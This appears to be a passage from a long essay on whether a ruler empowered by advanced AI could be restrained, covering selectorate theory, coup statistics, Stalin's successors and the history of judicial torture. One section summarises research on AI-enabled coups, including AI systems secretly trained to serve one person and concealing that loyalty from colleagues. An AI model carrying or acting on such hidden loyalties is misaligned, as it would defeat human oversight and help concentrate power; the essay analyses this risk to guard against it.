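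The cases in the table allow a crude estimate of how much these changes matter. Twelve of the thirteen rulers, counting the Kims separately, have died or lost power, after about 208 years of rule between them:

| End | Rulers |
|---|---|
| Foreign armies | 5 |
| Natural death | 4 |
| Coup or rebellion | 2 |
| Political pressure from outside | 1 |

This comes to one regime ending for every 17 years of rule. If we exclude those ended by foreign armies, outside pressure or the ruler's natural death, only two remain, or one for every 104 years. The calculation assumes that the risk of a coup or rebellion would stay the same. But a ruler who lived longer would give his enemies more time to organise, and one guarded by machines would have much less to fear from them.

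A century of tyranny over the whole world would be horrifying, but the s-risks that worry people most involve far longer periods. For a regime to last a million years on average, its yearly risk of collapse would have to be about one in a million, or ten thousand times lower than the risk of a coup or rebellion in these cases. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that to entrench itself, a regime would have to eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, which it calls a tall order. Conquering the world would deal with external competition, but the ruler would still have to keep any revolt from succeeding and make sure that neither he nor his AI ever changed course.

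Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He would raise that to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all. These numbers imply at most about a one-in-five chance of a single world government, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. In a footnote, he considers a suggestion from Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate everyone else. He finds this highly implausible, because modern communications would let others copy the breakthrough before its inventors could take over. Someone who disagrees should put the chance of a lasting world tyranny above 5%, and the 25% figure may also be too low for a world government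 that starts as one man's dictatorship.

But most of that probability doesn't involve sadism. The totalitarians Caplan describes used terror mainly to change how people behaved, and he points out that drugs or genetic engineering could make a population so docile that its rulers no longer needed much violence. A ruler who wanted obedience might settle for that, but one who enjoyed other people's suffering would still want to hurt them, and could do so for as long as he stayed in power.

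## Whether coalitions restrain rulers

Macías's own nephew overthrew him. This was unusual for a ruler who had committed mass murder, but insiders often overthrow dictators. Skeptics take this as evidence that even an autocrat has to be careful how he behaves, because he depends on people who can abandon him. If so, a sadist in power would have colleagues who could stop him before he committed his worst atrocities.

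Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains where this power comes from. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. He can reward its members with private goods, such as cash and mansions, or with public goods, such as roads and honest courts, which benefit everyone. If enough members defect to a rival, he loses power.

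The best way for a ruler to keep his supporters depends on how many he needs, not on his character. Suppose he has $10 million to spend, and a clean water system would cost all of it and be worth $50 to each person in the country. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $10,000 in cash, so the country doesn't get clean water. If he needs a million, the cash comes to only $10 each, so he would do better to build the water system.

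Recent evidence on growth fits this. *The Personalist Penalty*, a 2025 working paper, compares democracies, one-man dictatorships, and dictatorships with working institutions. Wherever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the shortfall is mostly in the one-man regimes, and poor public goods are among the likely reasons.

In the theory, however, supporters who abandon a bad ruler risk losing their place, because a rival who wins will choose his own coalition. In the simplest version, a defector's chance of being included is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. That is 50% if a ruler needs half of all voters, but only 0.1% if he needs 1,000 members of a party of a million. Supporters in a narrow dictatorship therefore have a lot to lose by deserting, and may put up with a ruler they find appalling.

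A coalition protects its own members first, and they have little reason to object to what the ruler does to other people. Leopold II's Belgian supporters could demand decent treatment for Belgians, but that did not help the Congolese. A sadistic ruler who understood this would choose victims his supporters didn't care about.

### How often insiders remove a dictator

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) gives the best-known figures. They cover the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Svolik could establish how 303 of them fell.

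| Who or what removed the leader | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The usual summary, that insiders removed about two thirds of these leaders, is accurate. The share would be 65% if insiders removed none of the 13 leaders whose fate is unclear, and 69% if they removed all 13. Svolik calls all of these removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part, so the figure includes Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964.

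Coups seem to have become less important since then. Pan, Xu and Xu report in *Disguised Repression* that coups accounted for 33% of changes of authoritarian regime between 1946 and 2000 but only 9% between 2001 and 2017, when mass movements brought down twice as many regimes as coups did. These figures count regimes rather than leaders, so they don't contradict Svolik's. But mass uprisings are not a dependable replacement for coups. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, they occur in less than 4% of the years countries spend under autocratic rule.

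Svolik's count also doesn't show what the insiders objected to. A colonel who wanted the president's job counts the same as one who was sickened by the president's prisons. To restrain a sadist, supporters would have to threaten him over his cruelty, or at least over something that usually goes with it.

### How a dictator escapes his allies

Svolik argues that a dictator always has a motive to take power from his allies, and that no court can make him keep a promise to share it. The allies' only real deterrent is the threat to replace him, which often fails because revolt is dangerous.

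Suppose a dictator tries to take 1 of an ally's 10 units of power. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, so assume that a revolt has a 50% chance of success and that the ally loses everything if it fails. He can expect to have 0.5 × 10 = 5 units if he revolts and 9 if he gives in, so he gives in. When the dictator makes the next demand, the ally has less to defend and the dictator is stronger. If the ally had known he would end up with nothing, he would have done better to revolt at the start. But early demands can look like ordinary politics, and every ally would prefer that someone else took the risk.

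A dictator who gets away with this several times becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik expects this to be rare, though it can happen in any sort of dictatorship. Established autocrats usually leave office for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Foreign troops removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

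This limits how much the 68% should reassure a skeptic. Most of those coups were presumably against rulers who had never fully escaped their allies' control, while Althaus and Baumann worry about one who has.

The threat of a coup can even encourage a ruler to escape his coalition's control. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimate the risks of coup and revolution that leaders face and compare them with what the leaders do. They argue that leaders liberalize when the public is the greater danger and concentrate power when elites are. Allies who frighten a ruler without removing him may therefore lose some of their control over him.

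### Stalin's colleagues before and after his death

In 1932 the party official Martemyan Ryutin circulated a long document calling for Stalin's removal, and was sentenced to ten years in prison. By one account, which historians dispute, Stalin wanted him shot but the Politburo, the party's top committee, refused. Ryutin was shot in January 1937, when nobody was in a position to refuse Stalin.

Sergo Ordzhonikidze, an old friend of Stalin's who ran heavy industry, tried to protect his managers from arrest. He died in February 1937, probably by suicide. The Central Committee had the formal power to dismiss Stalin, but its members voted to expel one another. By Khrushchev's count, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected in 1934. In all, the police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938.

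The men closest to Stalin survived by helping him. Molotov, his prime minister, signed hundreds of lists of people to be shot. When the Politburo voted in 1948 to expel Molotov's wife from the party, he abstained. A few weeks later he apologised to Stalin for abstaining, but the police still arrested her.

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. On 27 March his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, nearly half of those in the camps. On 4 April they admitted that the police had used illegal methods to extract confessions from a group of mostly Jewish doctors accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. Even Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, pushed for much of this and ordered the police to stop torturing prisoners.

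Stalin's successors can't have become much kinder in the month after he died. But ending the terror made all of them safer, because none of them yet had his power and each had reason to fear that another would get it. In June the others arrested Beria, whom they feared most, and in December they had him shot. After that, losing a struggle at the top no longer meant death. When Molotov and his allies tried and failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957, Khrushchev made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia.

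This is some of the best evidence that sharing power can restrain even very bad people. It also helped millions of people who had no power, because once the police could no longer invent conspiracies among ministers, they invented fewer among engineers and peasants too. But the protection was far from complete. The amnesty left out most political prisoners, many of whom were not freed until the mid-1950s, and in 1956 the same leaders sent tanks into Hungary.

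The timing of the restraint further weakens the skeptics' case, since it returned only because Stalin died. His colleagues had failed to stop him in the 1930s, and they passed up an obvious chance to do so in 1941.

### Emperors and their guards

The Roman emperors provide a much longer series. Georgia Tech (2020) describes a statistical study by Joseph Saleh, an engineer who specialises in risk, which found that 62% of the 69 rulers of the unified empire from Augustus to Theodosius (about 43 men) died violently. FAPESP, a Brazilian research funder, describes another study that puts an emperor's chance of escaping assassination at about 20%. The studies measure slightly different things, since a violent death can also be a suicide or a death in battle, but being emperor was extremely dangerous by either measure.

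Some of these deaths look like cases of a coalition restraining its ruler. Members of Domitian's household killed him in 96, after he had executed people close to him and they feared being next. Commodus died in 192 in a plot that included his mistress and the commander of his guard.

But the guard killed the next emperor, Pertinax, less than three months into his reign, after he tried to impose discipline and paid the soldiers less than they wanted. The guard then auctioned the empire. The historian Cassius Dio reports that Septimius Severus, who took power later that year, advised his sons to enrich the soldiers and scorn everyone else, which summarizes selectorate theory. His son Caracalla raised the soldiers' pay and massacred people in Alexandria. In 217 the commander of Caracalla's guard, fearing for his own life, had him murdered.

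The guards who killed Roman emperors were defending their pay and their lives. The murders did cut some cruel reigns short, but they also removed reformers. A high chance of being murdered didn't stop men like Commodus and Caracalla from behaving as they did, and it may have made some emperors worse by giving them reasons to strike first.

### Rulers who need fewer people

If coalitions restrain cruelty, a dictator with a weak coalition should be more repressive. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) test this with data on personalist dictatorships in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, and conclude that repression increases as power becomes more personal.

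Three of the researchers explain the measure in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?* (2018). Most of its eight parts concern the leader's power relative to his party or the security forces. In 2018 Xi already controlled most appointments to the party's executive committee, and loyalty to him decided who got high office. But unlike Putin, he had no armed force loyal to him alone, so they judged that he hadn't yet crossed the threshold. The link with repression held up when they allowed for wars abroad and dissent at home.

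The effect is fairly small. *Civil Liberties in Personalising Autocracies* (Kooistra, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, finds only "slightly lower" civil liberties in more personalist countries. A related measure even shows the opposite pattern. In ratings compiled by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway for 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996, torture averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale where more than one party was legal and 2.8 elsewhere, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Perhaps people who can join an opposition party are more likely to defy the ruler and get arrested for it.

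Membership of the coalition can also be dangerous. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, argue that a dictator who brings rivals into his government has less need to censor and restrict the whole population, but more reason to imprison, torture or kill those rivals, because they can build support from inside. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if joining the coalition simply protected insiders.

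Much of the violence under personalist rule may also come from incompetence. Kooistra summarises research suggesting that a dictator who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, constantly moves them around, and sets rival agencies to watch each other. Police who can't find the real plotters then round up whole neighbourhoods. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* argues similarly that a ruler's repression and bad judgment reinforce each other until better-informed subordinates can't prevent a disaster.

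An AI-empowered ruler would have competent police and good information, so he would avoid much of this violence. Personalist dictators have few restraints, but they are also afraid, and nobody has data on a ruler who was free of both restraint and fear. The evidence on personalist dictators therefore can't settle the earlier disagreement over whether an autocrat's supporters make him ruthless or hold him back.

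### Five rulers instead of one

Some people hope that a small group would be safer than a single ruler. Even a skeptic who thinks powerful people are only slightly worse than average would prefer that a small, cooperative group control one AI, because an exceptionally bad person would then be less likely to have complete control.

Suppose five people rule the world by majority vote, and each independently has a 5% chance of being sadistic. The chance that at least three of them are is:

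10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12%, or roughly one fortieth of the risk from a single ruler.

The five would probably not be independent, however. They might have chosen one another, or all have come through the same struggle. Suppose one group in ten wins power in a violent struggle, and each member of such a group has a 32% chance of being sadistic, compared with 2% in other groups. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a sadistic majority rises to 1.9%. If the five always shared the same character, the group would offer no protection.

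| | Sadistic majority | At least one sadist |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 5% | 5% |
| Five independent rulers | 0.12% | 23% |
| Five, sometimes from a violent struggle | 1.9% | 17% |
| Five who are always alike | 5% | 5% |

The last column matters because a sadist may not need a majority that shares his tastes. If two colleagues were callous enough to accept, he could support them on the issues they care about, such as who gets which galaxies, in return for permission to treat some group of victims as he likes.

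Suppose each of five independent rulers has a 5% chance of being sadistic and a 30% chance of being callous. In 23.5% of such groups, at least three rulers will be sadistic or callous. This includes the 14.3% of groups with at least three callous rulers and no sadist, where no one would ask for victims. In the remaining 9.2%, a sadist could assemble a majority. That is nearly twice the 5% risk from a single ruler.

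A malevolent ruler in a coalition would control a smaller share of the universe, so the total suffering might be smaller too. But even a fifth of an astronomical amount of suffering is astronomical. Groups can also make cruelty easier by spreading the blame, as in the experiments on destroying other people's money.

If any one of the five could instead veto the deal, a sadist would get his way only if all the others were sadistic or callous, and the chance would fall to about 0.3%. He could still use his own veto to extort a concession, so the others would have to be willing to accept deadlock. With five rulers, the protection depends at least as much on the voting rule as on the number of people.

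### Soldiers who can't refuse

All of these restraints depend on a ruler needing people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need. The paper considers systems that are better than the top human experts in areas such as weapons design and political strategy, and that can control robots to do physical work.

Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, so today even a dictator has to keep many people willing to obey. An AI workforce could instead be loyal to one person. If the soldiers were machines, nobody could refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines also ran the power stations, a general strike would achieve nothing. After a coup, the new ruler could replace the people who had helped him, including his closest allies, which would reduce what selectorate theory calls his winning coalition to himself.

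A plotter might not need the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. They also worry about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could instruct his systems to build the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve everybody, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones until it reached military robots.

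In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson says that today's systems aren't clever enough to hide such a loyalty well. He expects later ones to be better at it, and compares them to human spies who fool their colleagues for years. He also imagines a leader quietly diverting 1% of his company's computing power, which might equal a million very able people plotting for him.

An online debate about AI and democracy centered on the same point. One participant thinks democracy exists mainly because states have needed people for skilled work and war, and expects the powerful to discard everyone else once that need ends. Another cited Norway, which was already a rich democracy when it found oil and didn't become noticeably more authoritarian, but admitted knowing of no other such case. Oil provides far less than 95% of Norway's income, and the government still relies on Norwegian soldiers, officials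 and taxpayers, so the example shows only that institutions can survive a moderate drop in the state's dependence on its people.

### Getting there without allies

Skeptics can reply that a plotter would have to overcome rival AI companies, his own government and other countries with nuclear weapons, and that he would need human help until machines can do nearly everything. Davidson himself says that hundreds of people now work on each leading AI system and might notice and report any tampering. If the plotter were known to be a sadist, many of them would have strong reasons to stop him.

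This lowers the risk, but it tests a person's reputation more than his character. A sadist who hid his tastes would pass, and his allies could then lose their hold on him gradually, as the allies Svolik describes do. Replacing one department with machines would seem like a sensible way to save money and hardly worth a confrontation. Once he had replaced enough departments, the remaining officials could no longer restrain him by withholding their cooperation.

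Other countries are a better safeguard. Davidson and colleagues accept that if coup leaders controlled only one state, outsiders could prevent them from locking in their rule forever, although states might sign permanent treaties not to interfere with one another. But they fear that very fast AI progress could let one country dominate all the rest, and a coup there would then be enough to make the leaders' rule permanent. The strength of the skeptics' reply therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the leading country and the leading company get.

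Davidson and colleagues recommend measures meant to restore the check on rulers that human soldiers and officials used to provide. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, as a conscript can. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person could direct enough of it to seize power. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while working to take control. But they think even powerful people have good reason to support the protections now, while nobody can be sure of being the one who ends up in control.

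The skeptic who thinks power improves people disagrees in part, arguing that several rivals, each with an obedient AI, might do terrible things out of fear of one another, so one secure ruler could be safer. Stalin's successors are a partial counterexample, since they ended the terror because they feared one another. But they could arrest Beria with a handful of officers, and none of them had an army of machines.

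## What the decline of judicial torture shows about elite values

A coalition restrains a ruler only if he fears it, but skeptics also point to judicial torture, which many rulers abolished when they had little to fear. In 1740, courts in most of continental Europe could legally torture suspects to make them confess. A century later hardly any could, and most of the rulers who banned it were absolute monarchs whom nobody had forced to do so.

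Judicial torture is torture that a court orders under legal rules. It is better documented than most cruelty because governments recorded when their judges could use it and when they had to stop. The reasons governments changed their minds are less clear.

### Two eyewitnesses or a confession

Early medieval courts often left hard cases to God. A suspect might have to carry a hot iron, and the court judged him by how well his hand healed. In 1215 a Church council turned against these ordeals, and continental courts gradually adopted a system of proof that scholars had built from Roman and Church law. To execute someone, a judge needed either two reliable eyewitnesses or a confession. If one witness saw a man run from a house with a bloody dagger and another found the body inside, the judge still couldn't execute him unless he confessed.

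Few murders had the two respectable eyewitnesses that courts required to convict without a confession. According to the economist Friedman, who draws on the legal historian John Langbein, a judge who had "half-proof", meaning one eyewitness or circumstantial evidence of similar weight, could have the suspect tortured. A confession made under torture didn't count because it wasn't voluntary, so the court asked the suspect to repeat it the next day. If he refused, he was tortured again.

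*Interrogational Torture in Criminal Proceedings* (Krey 2015) describes the rules on torture in the Carolina, a criminal code that the German emperor Charles V issued in 1532. Judges had to have serious evidence before they tortured anyone, and the code listed what would suffice. They had to weigh the evidence in the suspect's favour. If in doubt, they had to send the file to a higher court or to the law professors at the nearest university. But the code left the length and severity of the torture to the discretion of "a good and reasonable judge". Many courts ignored the limits, and the professors often approved the torture anyway.

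The rules also protected the people who made them. Nobles, clergymen and doctors of law were normally exempt, and most of the victims were poor people or travellers. Witch trials were an exception, and in 1589 a court in Trier had Dietrich Flade, a judge and former head of the university, tortured and burned as a witch. Krey puts the deaths in Europe's witch trials at about 100,000, though many historians now prefer about half that. Courts tortured people who had already confessed to make them name other witches, and then tortured the people they named. Suspects admitted to having sex with the devil, and such confessions eventually helped convince educated people that torture could make anybody say anything.

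### The monarchs who banned it

| State | Year | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1740, completely in 1754 | Frederick II |
| Denmark | 1770 | Christian VII, through his minister Struensee |
| Sweden | 1772 | Gustav III |
| Austria and Bohemia | 1776 | Maria Theresa |
| France | 1780 and 1788 | Louis XVI |
| Tuscany | 1786 | Grand Duke Leopold |
| Russia | 1801 | Alexander I |
| Bavaria | 1806 | Maximilian I Joseph |

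Torture did not always end when the law banned it. Sweden's law code of 1734 prohibited judicial torture, but a Stockholm prison kept a torture chamber called the Rose Chamber, where guards hung prisoners in chains in knee-deep, icy water. Gustav III closed it in September 1772, less than six weeks after a coup had given him most of the power in Sweden. The parliament that had governed for the previous half century had left the chamber open.

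Maria Theresa took longer to persuade. GHDI, an online archive of German history, shows an engraving from her criminal code of 1769 that sets out the procedure for torture in meticulous detail. She let the jurist Joseph von Sonnenfels keep criticising the code. She abolished torture in 1776, or in 1777 by GHDI's dating. In France, Louis XVI first abolished the torture of suspects who hadn't confessed. Eight years later he abolished the torture used to make condemned prisoners name their accomplices.

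Writers put pressure on these rulers but had no power to remove them. Nobles and officials had little personal reason to want a ban, because courts rarely tortured people like them. The bans mainly protected vagrants and thieves, whereas Stalin's successors ended the terror largely to protect themselves. This supports the skeptics' case, though the rulers also gave up very little by banning torture.

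Some governments that had abolished torture still brutally punished people they thought had betrayed them. Struensee, the royal doctor who had ended torture in Denmark, fell from power in January 1772 after an affair with the queen. That April an executioner cut off his right hand, beheaded him and quartered his body in front of a crowd.

### Frederick's order and its exceptions

Frederick II became king of Prussia on 31 May 1740. On 3 June he ordered his courts to stop using torture, except in cases of treason and of murders with many victims or many culprits, where the court needed to identify accomplices. Some historians say he kept the order unpublished so that criminals would still fear torture, though news of it soon won him praise abroad.

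Frederick the Great had practical as well as moral reasons for banning torture in Prussia. In a Berlin murder case, a court had threatened an innocent young man with the rack before the real killer turned up, which embarrassed its supporters. In an essay on the reasons for making and repealing laws, Frederick called torture "as cruel as it is useless". He wrote that it would be better to pardon twenty guilty people than to sacrifice one innocent person, and that Prussian justice had worked perfectly well since the ban.

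Nobody could have forced Frederick II to abolish torture. *Die Kriminalpolitik Preußens unter Friedrich Wilhelm I. und Friedrich II* (Schmidt, 1914) finds that the king's will was decisive in every question of criminal law. Frederick could overrule any verdict. When his ministers asked him in 1743 to stop reviewing so many sentences himself, he refused, reportedly because officials in the provinces would then mistreat people as they pleased. His father, Frederick William I, had held the same power but used it differently. Frederick William believed that he ruled as God's deputy and that crimes were sins for which God demanded blood, whereas Frederick thought that families had invented kings for their own safety.

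In 1754 Frederick removed the exceptions as well. This is probably the best evidence that a ruler's distaste for torture mattered. Treason and conspiracy are the crimes for which a king would find torture most useful, and he gave it up when nobody was demanding it.

But Frederick the Great went on using cruelty where he thought it worked. In 1749 he told executioners to strangle robbers secretly before breaking them on the wheel. This spared them the pain of having their bones broken, but the crowd, unaware that the robbers were already dead, still saw a horrifying punishment. The historian Macaulay writes in his *Critical and Historical Essays* that the Prussian army flogged its soldiers so brutally that they considered being shot a lighter punishment.

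Frederick also made some executions more frightening. Some people who wanted to die believed that suicide would send them to hell, so they killed a stranger, often a child, in order to repent and be executed with a priest's blessing. Frederick had little religion himself, but he used their religious fears to deter them, issuing an ordinance in 1769 that denied them the priest.

Frederick's courts didn't stop hurting suspects, either. According to Koch, in *Folter und Gewaltanwendung im deutschen Strafprozess*, other violent ways of forcing people to testify remained part of Prussian and German procedure until 1848. For example, judges could have a suspect thrashed for stubbornly denying the charge. Krey explains that people at the time didn't regard this as torture. It must have seemed mild compared with the rack. Frederick's record suggests that he disliked pointless pain but was willing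 to inflict it when it served a purpose, which is roughly what skeptics expect of most rulers.

### From Damiens to the prison yard

Public executions changed more slowly. In January 1757 a servant called Robert-François Damiens stabbed Louis XV with a penknife and wounded him slightly. The judges had Damiens's legs crushed to make him name accomplices, but he seems to have had none. On 28 March, in a square in central Paris, executioners burned his hand, tore his flesh with pincers and poured molten lead into the wounds. They then tied horses to his arms and legs to pull him apart, and when the horses couldn't, the executioners cut through his joints.

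Fashionable people paid for a good view. Casanova, who watched from a rented window with friends, wrote that he had to turn away and cover his ears against the screams, while two of the women beside him didn't move. It is hard to know whether the women enjoyed watching. They may have thought that a man who had attacked the king deserved the torture, which would make them more like believers in harsh punishment than sadists.

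France never did this to anyone again. It introduced the guillotine in 1792 as a quick and equal death, but continued to use it in public until June 1939, when the last public guillotining took place outside a prison in Versailles. Prussia had moved its executions inside prison walls in 1851, and Britain did so in 1868.

Disgust at the spectators contributed a lot to this decline. Charles Dickens watched a London hanging in 1849 and wrote to *The Times* about how the crowd had joked and howled. He asked the government to hang people in private, a reform that spares the public an ugly scene but does much less for the person being hanged.

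### Did rulers become kinder?

The traditional explanation is that educated people came to feel more sympathy for strangers. Cesare Beccaria, a nobleman from Milan, attacked torture in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which reformers across Europe read. He argued that torture frees strong villains and condemns weak innocents. He suggested that a mathematician could therefore do the judge's job by calculating, from a man's muscles and nerves, how much pain would make him confess to a given crime.

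In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt links the new sympathy to novels such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, which let readers share the feelings of a servant girl. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) makes a similar argument about the spread of reading. If they are right, elites gave up torture because they minded it, and a future ruler who had absorbed the same culture might mind it too.

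Sympathy fits the timing of the bans of the 1770s and 1780s better than that of Frederick's order, which came 24 years before Beccaria's book and five months before *Pamela*. Hunt points out that even Voltaire changed his mind between Frederick's order and the later bans. In 1762 a court in Toulouse tortured Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, and broke him on the wheel for a murder he almost certainly hadn't committed. Voltaire's first writings on the case attacked religious bigotry, and he turned against torture itself only some years later.

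Langbein argues in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977) that judicial torture declined because courts gained other ways to deal with suspects, and he calls the idea that philosophers ended it a fairy tale. Courts had been using torture less and less for over a century by the time Beccaria wrote. States had begun to sentence criminals to row in galleys or work in prisons, and judges could impose these lesser punishments without two witnesses or a confession, so they no longer had to choose between torturing a probable murderer and letting him go.

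Suppose a court has half-proof against 100 people, 80 of whom are guilty. Under the old rules, it tortures all 100, of whom 10 confess and hang and 90 go free. Under the new rules, it sends all 100 to the galleys for five years without torturing anyone. A king who cared only about order would prefer the new rules, because they punish ten times as many people, even though 20 of them are innocent. These numbers are invented, but studies of eighteenth-century French courts find that torture was rare and seldom produced a confession.

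English juries could convict on circumstantial evidence, so ordinary courts didn't need torture and didn't regularly use it. But the royal council authorised it in about 80 known cases between 1540 and 1640, many of them involving suspected plots against the crown. English rulers had the same culture as English judges, but they used torture when they were frightened.

Krey thinks the law of proof only partly explains judicial torture. Courts often tortured suspects whom two good witnesses had already identified. They also tortured witnesses, and ordered condemned men burned with hot irons on the way to the scaffold. Contempt for the poor was evidently part of the reason, because judges who only wanted evidence would have tortured nobles as often as beggars. A case against a nobleman could be just as short of witnesses.

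He also observes that German courts kept the old rules of proof for decades after they could no longer use torture, and criminal justice didn't collapse. Judges imposed milder sentences on strong suspicion, or suspended a case without acquitting anyone. Krey uses this to show that torture was never inevitable, but it also fits Langbein's view that those milder sentences made torture unnecessary.

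Langbein's theory doesn't explain as well why rulers stopped torturing condemned prisoners to make them name their accomplices. The court had already convicted these prisoners, so a new law of proof didn't make their answers any less useful. Frederick gave up this kind of torture in 1754 and Louis XVI in 1788, each after he had given up torturing suspects. That order is what we would expect if rulers first gave up the cruelty they needed least. But they did eventually give up this kind too, and sympathy, or at least doubt about what tortured people say, seems to explain that better than the new law of proof does.

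Michel Foucault was much less impressed by the reformers. His *Discipline and Punish* (1975) opens with Damiens on the scaffold and then quotes the timetable of a Paris prison for young offenders, written about eighty years later, which accounted for every hour of an inmate's day. He thought the reformers aimed "not to punish less, but to punish better". Public executions were risky because the crowd might side with the condemned man, whereas prison guards could watch an inmate constantly and train him to obey.

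Joseph II of Austria, Maria Theresa's son, could be an example. *Torture and execution*, a page on Habsburg history, credits him with writing the ban on torture into his criminal code and abolishing most capital punishment. But he made some of the convicts he spared haul barges up the Danube in chains, and by one count about 60% of them died within a few years. He thought long, visible misery would deter people better than a quick death.

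Foucault's account fits the growth of prisons between about 1790 and 1840 quite well, but fits the end of torture less well because Frederick acted half a century earlier, when Prussia had no such prisons. If Foucault is right, though, the decline of torture is little evidence of kindness. It would also give us reason to worry about rulers with AI, who could supervise people far more closely than any prison governor.

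Pieter Spierenburg's *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984) gives elites somewhat more credit. He found that Amsterdam's courts had largely given up mutilation in the seventeenth century, well before the Enlightenment or the modern prison. In his view, elites slowly became more uncomfortable at the sight of pain, and stable states had less need to show their strength through public punishment. This account best explains why mutilation faded first, torture next, and public hanging only a hundred years later. But people who are uncomfortable seeing suffering may still accept it when it is out of sight.

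The distinction matters for a ruler who could have machines carry out his cruelty out of sight. People in the eighteenth century could already do something similar by having cruelty carried out overseas. In 1788, the year Louis XVI ended the last form of judicial torture in France, a planter named Nicolas Le Jeune burned the legs of two enslaved women in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, claiming they were poisoners. Officials found the women still alive in chains, and both soon died. The other planters supported Le Jeune, and the colony's courts let him go.

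None of the four explanations is complete, and more than one can be true. Langbein's is probably the most important for the timing, because it shows why kings no longer needed torture by the time the bans came, and so could accept Beccaria's arguments while giving up little.

Rulers reversed some of the reforms when they next felt threatened. Leopold abolished the death penalty in Tuscany along with torture in 1786, but restored it for rioters in 1790. Austria brought back capital punishment for treason in 1795, when revolutionary France was at war with most of its neighbours, and extended it to other serious crimes in 1803. But neither state brought back judicial torture, which suggests that rejecting it had become more than a fashion.

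### Torture returns

Germany introduced the first of these bans, but less than 200 years later its officials were again torturing prisoners under official rules. In June 1937 officials from the justice ministry and the Gestapo, the secret police, met to regulate the beating of prisoners during interrogation. They agreed on a limit of 25 blows with a cane and required a doctor to be present from the tenth. They also wanted every office to use the same type of cane, to prevent arbitrary treatment. A 1942 order allowed harsher methods against communists, saboteurs and other supposed enemies, but only to extract information about plots, not confessions to their own crimes. Frederick had exempted much the same cases from his ban in 1740.

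In January 1939 Stalin telegraphed regional party and police chiefs that the party's Central Committee had permitted "physical pressure" on prisoners since 1937, and that they should keep using it against obvious enemies. He argued that capitalist secret services did the same to communists. That year interrogators made the theatre director Vsevolod Meyerhold, who was 65, lie face down while they beat his feet and back with a rubber strap. He confessed to spying, then withdrew the confession and described the beatings in a letter to Molotov. A firing squad shot him in February 1940.

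Soviet police hardly needed these confessions, because they could convict anyone they liked in a secret trial that took a few minutes. Stalin may have wanted the confessions in order to discover further plots or to convince his colleagues that the plots were real, but he may also have enjoyed reading them, and we can't tell which from a written justification.

Democracies tortured people as well. In 1957 French paratroopers in Algiers used electric shocks and water on people they suspected of helping the independence movement. Paul Teitgen, a senior police official there whom the Gestapo had tortured, recognised the marks on the prisoners. He resigned that September, after counting more than 3,000 people who had vanished in custody. Britain admitted in 2013 that its colonial forces had tortured Kenyans in the 1950s, and paid about £20 million to more than 5,000 survivors. After the attacks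 of September 2001, American government lawyers wrote memos on which interrogation methods the CIA could use. In March 2003 its interrogators poured water over one prisoner's face 183 times to simulate drowning.

The sociologist Christopher Einolf argues in *The Fall and Rise of Torture* (2007) that no theory of why torture declined in the nineteenth century can explain why it became so common in the twentieth. If torture declined because people became more sympathetic, it shouldn't have returned. He thinks the kinds of people tortured never really changed. States have mostly tortured people who aren't full members of society, such as slaves, foreigners, prisoners of war and despised minorities, and have tortured their own citizens chiefly for treason. The twentieth century had more and larger wars, which put more outsiders under soldiers' control. Governments also began to treat many more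 kinds of opposition as treason.

This explanation fits the evidence better than a steady growth of kindness does. It also explains how French officials could ban torture in Paris and tolerate it in Saint-Domingue. It only partly supports the skeptical case. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies and perhaps no wars, which would remove one of the main reasons for torture, but he would also decide for himself who counted as a full member of society.

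### Methods that leave no marks

Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy* (2007) finds that police and soldiers who have to worry about journalists, judges and human rights groups often keep torturing but switch to methods that leave few scars, such as electricity, water, loud noise and forced standing. The French in Algiers, for example, gave electric shocks with hand-cranked generators from army telephones. Democracies, where exposure is most damaging, pioneered many of these techniques.

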